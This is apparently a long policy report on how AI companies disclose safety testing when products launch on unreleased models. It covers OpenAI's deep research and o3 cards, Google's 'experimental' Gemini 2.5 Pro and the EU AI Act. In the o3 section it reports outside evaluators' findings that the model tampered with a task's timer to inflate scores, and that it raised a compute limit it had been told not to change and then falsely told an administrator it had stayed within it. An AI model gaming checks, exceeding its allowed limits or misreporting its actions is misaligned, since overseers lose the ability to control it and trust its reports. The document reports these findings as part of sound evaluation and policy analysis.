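In the card, OpenAI called the launched version "final" but did not say whether this meant the version of 2 February or that of 25 February, or whether the two differed. A Pro subscriber therefore can't be certain that the figures after safeguards describe the agent as it was during those 23 days.

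### A persuasion rating that depended on the product

OpenAI tested persuasion partly with posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human judges would prefer an argument by deep research to one by a random human about 80% to 90% of the time, roughly the same rate as for OpenAI's other recent models. In a simulated scam, deep research got GPT-4o to hand over money in 36% of conversations. In a game where the goal was to trick GPT-4o into using a secret word, deep research won 24% of the time, while o3-mini won 62%.

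These scores might have justified a Medium rating by themselves, but OpenAI gave a different reason in its summary of the rating. It said deep research was a "high-compute, high-latency model with low rate limits", so anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably choose something cheaper and faster.

This was a fair judgement of deep research in February. A tool that takes a quarter of an hour to answer and stops after 100 answers isn't much use for large-scale propaganda. But OpenAI had set the limit and could change it at any time, and on 24 April it raised the limit for Pro subscribers to 250. The tool was slow largely because it was built to browse at length. The cost may not have been much of an obstacle either, since Sam Altman had advertised the agent as "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value".

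None of this reasoning applies to the underlying model. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that the models typically answered "in under a minute". It also offered them to developers, who can connect a model to software that sends requests automatically. A rating that relies on a product's limits should lapse when the company offers the model without them, and OpenAI would then have to assess persuasion again.

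OpenAI didn't publish a new persuasion rating because it removed persuasion from its safety framework on 15 April, the day before o3's release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said the framework now covered only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI had already announced a rethink in the deep research system card, so the timing may have been unrelated to o3. But the last published persuasion rating for this line of models still depended on conditions that no longer held.

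### The o3 card

OpenAI published o3's system card on the day of release, when Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and many developers got access. The Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach High in any of the three remaining categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On biology, OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" warning and referred readers to the deep research card.

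Deep research and o3 needed separate system cards, because some of the February results for deep research would have been misleading if applied to o3. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, deep research gave false answers 13% of the time, compared with 33% for o3. Deep research did better because it could look things up and OpenAI had trained it to rely on searching. However, o3 was better at hacking once browsing was off.

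Unlike the February card, the April card also included results from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR tested earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days and found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of task attempts. In one task to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer.

Another outside group, Apollo Research, tested o3 and o4-mini for deception. In one test, the agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it said it had stayed within the original allowance. Neither METR nor Apollo thought the models were likely to cause a catastrophe. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also had early access.

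Neither card shows whether the version inside deep research behaved like this in February. If OpenAI had been required to publish a full report on the underlying model when outsiders first gained access to it, the company would have had to look for such behaviour, or at least admit that it hadn't. According to OpenAI's summary, METR concluded that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance and that testing during development may be necessary.

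OpenAI's web copies of these cards can mislead readers about timing. The o3 card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out. The deep research card now has a table of thresholds from the April 2025 framework where the original PDF lists risks and safeguards, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had judged deep research by rules it hadn't yet written.

### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

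OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version, has a broad rule on what to test. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an earlier safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
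- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as new features or publishing the weights, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- small updates, or smaller models trained from larger ones, that turn out unexpectedly capable.

Deep research would clearly qualify as an agent, whether or not OpenAI had released o3. The example about changed conditions also addresses the weakness in the persuasion rating, at least for the categories that remain. If a model is safe enough only because users get 100 slow queries a month, offering it to developers without that limit should prompt a new assessment.

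A footnote weakens this somewhat. If OpenAI has found a model falls below High, versions fine-tuned from it will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe they are much more capable. The assessed model need not have been released, so OpenAI could assess an unreleased model internally, fine-tune it into a product and rely on the first assessment. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

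The rule on publication is much vaguer. OpenAI promises to release its findings for "major deployments", without defining the phrase or setting a date, and it may redact or summarise them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version, says the company will keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for deep research among others. This wording treats a product built on an unreleased model as a frontier model release, which is what the critics had wanted. But OpenAI published the deep research findings "with" the release only if the release took place on 25 February, and on that reading the product's previous 23 days on the Pro plan still don't count as a release.

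The framework requires testing for agents that only staff use, but includes no separate commitment to publish. Before large-scale internal use, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) considered this a clear improvement on the first version, which had one sentence on the subject, but wrote that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

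Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's framework demands and which it merely encourages or allows. They concluded, as their title states, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework's decision rules give this conclusion some support, since OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The board may reverse such a decision, but it doesn't have to approve it first.

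Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, on the grounds that they had played no operational part, though they had been useful to outsiders. Under the new scheme, OpenAI would have described the hacking abilities of both o1 and deep research as below High, so the public would have missed the first sign of a rise. About eighteen months after deep research received that first Medium rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a model that met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

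OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before it had such a model. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it as Astra neared the threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out separate safeguards for models in research, internal use and external use. A Pro-only launch like that of February 2025 would count as external use from its first day.

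## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label, March to August 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card four weeks after OpenAI published its card for deep research. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the model on 25 March in *Gemini 2.5*, calling it Google's most intelligent and writing that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google offered the model directly, under its own name, and within four days anyone with the Gemini app could use it for free. The company explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental".

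### Who could use the model, and what they could read about it

| Date in 2025 | Who had access | What Google had published on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Anyone using AI Studio, Google's site for developers, free within limits; paying subscribers in the Gemini app | Nothing specific to the model |
| 29 March | All users of the Gemini app, free | The same |
| 4 April | Also developers who paid for a "public preview" with much higher limits | The same |
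| 16 April | The same | A first model card, without results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | The same | A longer card with those results |
| 17 June | Customers of the "stable" version | A full technical report later that month |

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said Google would publish a card at the production launch, covering safety tests it had already run.

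This release does not seem to have been limited. Google had already opened the model to the app's free users, saying in a post reproduced by Android Authority (2025) that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, noted the missing card and called it "a rather widespread release". The free programming interface was limited to 25 requests a day. But the day after Doshi's explanation, Google began selling access at up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily maximum, as SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025) reports. At that rate, one developer could send 2.88 million requests a day.

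When OpenAI released deep research without a system card, it could at least say that only Pro subscribers had access. Google had no such excuse, because it didn't limit who could use Gemini 2.5 Pro and only labeled it experimental. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model or be misled by it, while a label reduces harm only if people act differently after reading it. Some will, such as a bank that decides not to build its customer service on an experimental model, but someone who wants help breaking into a computer has no reason to care about the label.

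### What "experimental" and "preview" meant

Google defined its labels in its documentation for developers. In late 2024, Google's *Experimental models* described experimental models as not for production use but "available for all users". Google could replace one with another without notice and did not guarantee that it would ever become a stable model. The definition concerns how long a version will last, not whether Google has finished testing it for danger.

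Google also changed its definition of a preview model. In spring 2025 it said a preview model "may not be suitable for production use", and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. By 2026 it said a preview model "may be used for production". A duty that began when a model left preview would therefore have come to cover less, even if its wording stayed the same.

Google applied both the "experimental" and "preview" labels to the same model. It ran the benchmarks for its first "Preview" model card on the experimental version of 25 March, and in May it added a footnote renaming the model in that card "Experimental (03-25)". Google could therefore have published the same card when people began using the model in March, if the tests were ready.

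Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows that the model changed twice after March. Google released a new version on 6 May and declared a third version stable in June. It could fairly have said in its defence that these changes were coming, but it handled the May version by updating the card. It ran its automated safety tests on that version, checked it for child safety and repeated some of the hacking tests, but relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a modest revision, and it suggests that an early card can still be useful after the model changes.

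### What the cards contained

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model launched, and was seven pages long, not counting the cover. Google gave the results of five automated tests, all as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its text safety policies, for example, had fallen by 3.6%. Google didn't give the older model's scores, so readers can't tell how often either model violated the policies. Google said it had also run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, but gave no results from them.

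Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he thought Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said it would publish a more complete report once per model family, after the final version was generally available.

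On 28 April, 34 days after users first got access to the model, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the dangerous-capability results. Google found that the model reached none of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It did reach an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 11 of 28 medium-difficulty challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months, so it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards.

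In the May version of the card, Google explained why it doesn't tie these tests to each release. It sets the warning thresholds well below the critical levels, and it tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. The method worked in this case, but it would also let Google launch a model before it had finished testing it, which is what Bankston suspected. In April Google wrote that its evaluations had taken place "prior to release". The May version no longer has those words, perhaps through ordinary editing, and Google didn't date the dangerous-capability tests in either version.

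Google had also revised some of its ordinary safety tests by May, and the results for the unchanged March model changed considerably. Its reported improvement at following instructions while remaining safe fell from 12.6% to 4.3%. Google warned that the new results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A card published sooner would have had the same weakness, but so did the one readers got in April.

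### The British institute and the parliamentarians' letter

Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer model card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them.

In August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March. The spokesperson also said that Google's models undergo checks by the institute "as part of our development process". Both statements can be true if development continues until the stable version, a reading that the "experimental" label supports. Tests in April or May would then come before general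 availability but after the public had the model.

TIME published this on 29 August together with an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not free Google from its obligations. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists their three requests. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers for each release and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments, including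 those from Seoul.

The first request would have settled the argument over the label, since the duty would have begun in March whatever Google called the model.

PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes two separate charges. It accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first model card was late and did not mention outside testing. It alleges an explicit breach of another promise, to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The second charge is stronger, because Google took more than four months to answer a direct question from reporters that it could have answered in a sentence. An explanation that arrives only after a public campaign does little to fulfil the promise, though Google might say that the promise has no deadline.

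### Stein-Perlman's objections

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised OpenAI's revised framework that spring, didn't feel good about the letter. He thought public deployment was a bad time to demand information about capabilities, partly because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models. He doubted that Google had broken its promise to report capabilities publicly, since neither the Seoul text nor the White House text required a report by launch day. He also wrote that Google was at worst third-best at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. TIME's reporting supports him on xAI, which had released Grok 4 in July and still hadn't published a safety report for it.

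People who replied pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's second charge and to the institute's late access. He apologised for criticising without reading everything and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, but added that maybe he didn't care much about these particular commitments. Others defended the focus on Google DeepMind, arguing that it has its headquarters in London, that the signatories were British politicians, and that fewer people knew of its lapse because its reputation was better than Meta's or xAI's.

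One participant responded to the lack of a deadline by arguing that people naturally take a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that a company that means something else should say so, for instance by promising results within two months. Another preferred a deadline of one month after launch, arguing that a same-day deadline would lead to rushed tests. Google would have met that deadline with its first card but missed it by three days with its dangerous-capability results.

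Some critics saw the late report mainly as a sign that Google had not tested thoroughly before launch and had used no outside testers. The evidence doesn't establish that. Google has confirmed that the British institute got access late, but has not said when the other testers got the model.

Stein-Perlman's point about internal use is a good reason to want some information before launch day, but the people who began using Gemini in March still needed the test results then.

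### Models under code names

Some outsiders had used Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. The previous weekend, visitors to LMArena noticed a model called "Nebula" whose answers described it as Google's, according to TestingCatalog's *Evidence mounts for Google to reveal a new Gemini model*. Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* confirms that this was Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, shows a user two answers from unnamed models and ranks the models by users' votes. Developers can enter a model there before they announce it.

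The practice had already drawn attention in April 2024, when a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site. Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, found that anyone could pick it from a menu and prompt it directly. He thought it was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and found the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". The model disappeared within days. A renamed version soon returned, but only in random pairings, and an error message showed that it ran on OpenAI's platform (Willison, 2024, *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*). OpenAI released the model as GPT-4o on 13 May and published its system card on 8 August.

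Since the change to random pairings, anyone who wants a particular model's help with something dangerous has had to keep submitting the request until that model comes up.

OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models, gives much fuller access. On 3 April 2025 it offered "Quasar Alpha", an unreleased model from an unnamed laboratory, free to all its users. *"Stealth" model* (2025) warned users that OpenRouter would log every prompt and answer for itself and the laboratory. On 14 April OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified the model as a test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was now generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it did not plan to publish one because the model was "not a frontier model".

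Chinese companies took up the method in 2026. "Hunter Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March with no developer's name, and many people took it for DeepSeek's next model until Xiaomi claimed it a week later, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起"匿名公测"* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists several more and describes anonymity as a way to win attention from foreign developers. One of them, "Ox Alpha", arrived on 20 August free of charge, and programmers connected it to coding agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that its unnamed provider kept every prompt.

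Comparison sites have a good reason to hide a model's developer, because voters who know which company made an answer may favour it. That reason is weaker on OpenRouter, where people use the model on their own code. They also have nobody to ask about safety tests. When "Union Alpha" appeared there in September 2026 with a promise of "frontier-level performance", its listing gave no developer or benchmark results, and OpenRouter's position was that it only routed the requests, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. An anonymous developer could still notify a regulator in confidence, or attach unsigned test results to the listing, and keep the test blind.

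## What counts as placing a model on the EU market

The European Union's AI Act deals with products built on unreleased models more directly than any of the voluntary promises do. Its duties for companies that make large general models begin when a company places a model on the market, which happens when it first offers EU customers a product that runs on the model. This applies even if the company calls the product "experimental" or doesn't sell the model separately. The Act is much less clear about models that only a company's own staff use. It also has companies give most of the information to a regulator, so customers may still have little to read on launch day.

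### The definitions

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A system is a model plus other components, such as a user interface, so chatbots and research agents are systems. Four definitions in Article 3 matter most for unreleased models.

A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Some models above that threshold still don't qualify, such as one trained with 10^24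 operations that can only transcribe speech.

Placing a model or system on the EU market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require that everyone can get access, so a $200 subscription counts as much as a free app.

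Putting into service applies only to systems and means supplying one for its first use, either directly to its user or for the company's "own use in the Union". Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The argument over staff-only models comes largely from this difference.

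The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the class. OpenAI therefore couldn't have relied on deep research's limit of 100 queries a month, as it did for the persuasion rating. The experts who drafted the safety rules for this class gave o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in it.

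### A company's own model in its own product

Under *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the EU AI Act, a company's model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the company builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. This covers a company that sells a research agent built on its own model, even if it hasn't released the model separately.

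A recital can guide how an article is read but can't override it, so a company might still argue from the articles alone that it never supplied the model. This argument would be weak because Article 3 refers to supplying a model for "use", and subscribers to an agent use the model inside it.

The recital also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover a company that used its model to summarise the minutes of staff meetings, but probably not one that used it to sort job applications.

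The next sentence of the recital provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do. The natural reading is that the exception doesn't cover these models, since the sentence comes straight after the exception and gives a reason for treating the most capable models differently. A company could reply that the duties begin at market placement elsewhere in the recital, so "always" means only "always, once on the market". But there would be little need to give that reason if the exception still applied to these models.

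### The Commission's examples

The guidelines list nine ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. They include offering it for the first time through a programming interface, as a download or through a cloud service. They also include building it into a web chatbot or mobile app. Most of the products that AI companies have launched on unreleased models are of these two kinds. The last is using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

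The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them has to be willing to go to court.

The guidelines also cover cases like Bing in 2023, where one company developed the model and another offered the product. If the developer supplies its model to the other company within the Union, the developer has placed the model on the market and must meet the duties for models, while the other company must meet the duties for systems. If the supply happens elsewhere, the developer still becomes responsible once the product reaches the Union, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution there, in which case the other company takes on the duties for models. Under these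 rules, OpenAI would have had to submit a report on GPT-4 as soon as Microsoft opened the Bing preview to people in the EU. The situation is different if a model stays outside the Union altogether, so the location of partners matters when a company gives access to only a chosen few, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". An anonymous developer that offers a model on OpenRouter under a code name uses neither, unless the code name counts as a trademark. A court seems very unlikely to let a company escape the Act by leaving its name off. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is the provider, and the example doesn't mention names.

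### When a later version is the same model

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run. It treats anything the same company later develops from that run as the same model, whether the work comes before or after market placement. A company therefore can't argue, on the Commission's view, that the version in its agent was a different model from the one it released later if both came from the same run. If the browsing model in deep research and the o3 released in April 2025 came from one pretraining run, the Commission would consider them one model.

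A company would gain little by arguing that the agent's version is a separate model. It would still have placed that version on the market on the day the agent launched, and it would have a second set of duties when it released the other model. The company could quote Recital 97, which mentions fine-tuning models "into new models", but the Commission applies that phrase to changes by other companies. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats another company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

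The broad definition also has the drawback that a model can be placed on the market only once, because the term means making it available for the first time. When the company later opens the model to every developer, that doesn't count as placing it on the market again, so any new duty has to come from the rules on updating the first report.

### The model report

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties, but must explain to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, how it meets them by other means. It may also get more requests for information.

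The rules for models with systemic risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it does so. The report must contain much more than most public system cards, including:

- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing other models;
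- which versions are on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

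The list of versions would have settled which version of deep research OpenAI had tested.

Signatories can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith. They must first send an interim report that gives their reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that materially changes the wider picture of risk. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that a launch-day deadline leads to rushed paperwork, because signatories get more time to write up the assessment but must still do it before launch.

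A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing at the time of use, and a material change in the products that contain the model. If the company causes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the update before users get the changed version. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company will replace it with a more capable one within a month.

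The company is the first to judge whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company could call each of many small changes immaterial even if together they made the model much more capable. The six-monthly update limits this problem for models on the market, though six months is a long time given how quickly these companies release new versions.

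All of these reports go to the AI Office. The public gets a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Unlike the White House commitments, the code sets a firm deadline for the private report, but it sets none for the public summary. EU law does require companies to publish a summary of their training data, but a subscriber can't learn from that how easily a malicious web page can hijack an agent.

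### Research, prototyping and the "research preview"

The Act excludes some research and testing from its scope, in three places.

| Provision | What it excludes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) and Recital 97 | Models in use for research, development or prototyping, which don't count as general-purpose models | Ends when the company places the model on the market |
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development | Research must be the sole purpose of both |
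| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service | Does not extend to testing in real-world conditions |

A paid preview that EU customers can sign up for would almost certainly fall outside all three exclusions, even though AI companies often call such early products "research previews" and do learn a great deal from watching people use them. The company is supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, so it has placed the model on the market, and the exclusions in Articles 3(63) and 2(8) no longer apply. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because a company that charges for access has at least one purpose besides science. Even if the company could call the preview a test, customers would be using the product for their own work, which is hard to distinguish from testing in real-world conditions.

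Making a preview free wouldn't change much, since the Act covers free supply too. Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as placed on the market from its first day in the EU.

A small, unpaid test is harder to classify. If a company asks twenty specialists to attack a model and report what they find, they are working on the company's product, and the company isn't really supplying them with one. The answer is less obvious if a few hundred invited customers use a model free for their own business. The Commission's general guide to EU product law defines commercial activity as supplying goods "in a business related context", and for non-profit suppliers it considers factors such as how regular the supplies are and what the supplier intends. On that approach, a long trial with future customers looks commercial even if it is free.

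### A paid agent on an unreleased model

The invented company launches its paid agent on day 90, and general availability follows on day 160. If some of its subscribers live in the EU, its model is above the 10^25 threshold and it has signed the code, its main deadlines would be as follows.

| Duty | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Within two weeks of estimating that training will pass the threshold, an estimate the company should make before pretraining starts |
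| Approve a safety framework | Within four weeks of that notice, and by day 76 at the latest |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before day 90 |
| Send the model report | Day 90, or about day 111 with an interim report on time |
| Update the report for general availability | Before day 160, if the change is material |
| Routine update | Six months after the last report |

Most of these duties depend on when the agent launches, so a company no longer has 70 days in which it can say that it hasn't released the model. The regulator also learns about the model well before anyone can use it. The update at day 160 is the least certain duty. Offering developers a programming interface without the agent's filters and monthly cap would usually be a material change in how people use the model, but the company could dispute that.

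The Act never applied to deep research in this way, because the duties for general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2025. OpenAI had opened the agent to subscribers in the EU on 5 February that year. Under the present rules, OpenAI would have had to give the AI Office at least an interim report that day and a full one within 15 business days, by 26 February. It published its system card on 25 February, so it might have met the EU deadline, although the card contained much less than a model report must. Subscribers would have waited just as long to read the card, because the code would not have required OpenAI to publish it sooner.

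Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. The European Commission applies this grace period to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and it defines a model broadly. A company could therefore take a pretrained model from early 2025, post-train it heavily and sell it in 2026 as something new. Under the wording of the guidelines, it would still count as the old model, and the company would have until August 2027 to comply. The largest companies replace their pretrained models fairly often, so this may not matter for long.

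### A model that only staff use

Companies often use their best models internally before anyone outside can. METR estimated in May 2026 that the strongest internal models were on average about two months ahead of the strongest public ones. If the Act doesn't cover this period of internal use, the regulator may learn little about a model just when the model is doing the most sensitive work, such as writing the code for its successor.

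Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a case for covering internal deployment, which Pistillo (2025) sets out at length in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. On this argument, a company that gives its staff in the EU an in-house coding agent has put a system into service, because it has supplied the system for its own use in the Union. Staff rarely work with a bare model, which needs an interface, tools and permissions to be of much use, so in practice the company has built its model into a system. Under Recital 97, a model built into a system that the company puts into service counts as placed on the market. The duties for models would then apply, even though nobody outside the company has access.

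Pistillo adds two arguments that the Act applies even when a company keeps the system itself abroad. First, staff in the EU who use the system are "deployers", whom the Act covers wherever the developer is based. Second, the Act covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, for instance when engineers in California send an AI system's research results to colleagues in Paris.

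Pistillo reads the research exclusions narrowly. In his view, Article 2(8) covers only what happens before any deployment, including deployment to staff. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the sole purpose, and Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research. To separate the two kinds of research, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions (less than a tonne of a substance a year) from work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps to train next year's commercial chatbot.

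The argument is plausible, and for systems it follows the wording of the Act closely. It is weaker for models, which are what the systemic-risk duties apply to. Article 2 mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and lawmakers could easily have added it if they had wanted to cover internal models. Pistillo has to rely on a recital to include them. He also offers a broader reading of "placing on the market" that would include use in a company's own business, but he admits that it fits the ordinary meaning of the words poorly and would leave little difference between that term and "putting into service".

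He also overstates how helpful the Commission's guidelines are. He cites their example of a model used for "internal processes", but the full example covers only processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights. Some internal use would meet that condition. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A company that relied that heavily on a particular model would struggle to argue that it was inessential to its products. That argument would be easier to make about a model that a few dozen researchers are trying out.

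Pistillo mentions Recital 97's exception for internal processes in a footnote, without discussing it. A company would centre its defence on that exception, but it may also help Pistillo's case, since there would be little need to exempt some internal use if internal use never counted as placing a model on the market. The provision that models with systemic risk are "always" subject to their obligations helps him too. These two points seem stronger than the analogy with chemicals, which Pistillo calls only a starting point. He notes that some pure science happens on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that EU privacy law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A court that adopted that definition could exempt much of AI companies' internal research.

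A company could also keep a model and all its outputs out of its European offices until launch. This would be easy for a company with no engineers in Europe but inconvenient for one with many.

Whether internal use triggers the Act is an open question. Pistillo calls it open too, but shortly afterwards his conclusion refers to a "clear-cut rule" that internal use does trigger the Act. Kwon and Casper, who accept much of his reasoning, write that key boundaries "remain untested". They also expect that for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed model report is due only at market placement. But they think internal use usually counts as market placement under Recital 97, and if so, the detailed report should be due as well. The code doesn't explain how its deadlines would work for a model that is never launched.

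Even if Apollo is wrong, some duties apply to a model while staff are using it, if the company plans to sell it later. The company should already have notified the Commission, perhaps before training began. Under the code, it must run lighter tests throughout development, at points it chooses. It must also report serious incidents whenever they happen, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the company never plans to sell the model, it can argue that the model is still in research and development and so isn't a general-purpose model under the Act.

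### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or the recall of a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes new prohibited practices and delays to some important obligations, including more time for high-risk systems. For products built on unreleased models, the most important change is who supervises them. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office alone now oversees a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group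 made both. The National Law Review reports that the office also has sole supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which would probably include a chat mode like Bing's.

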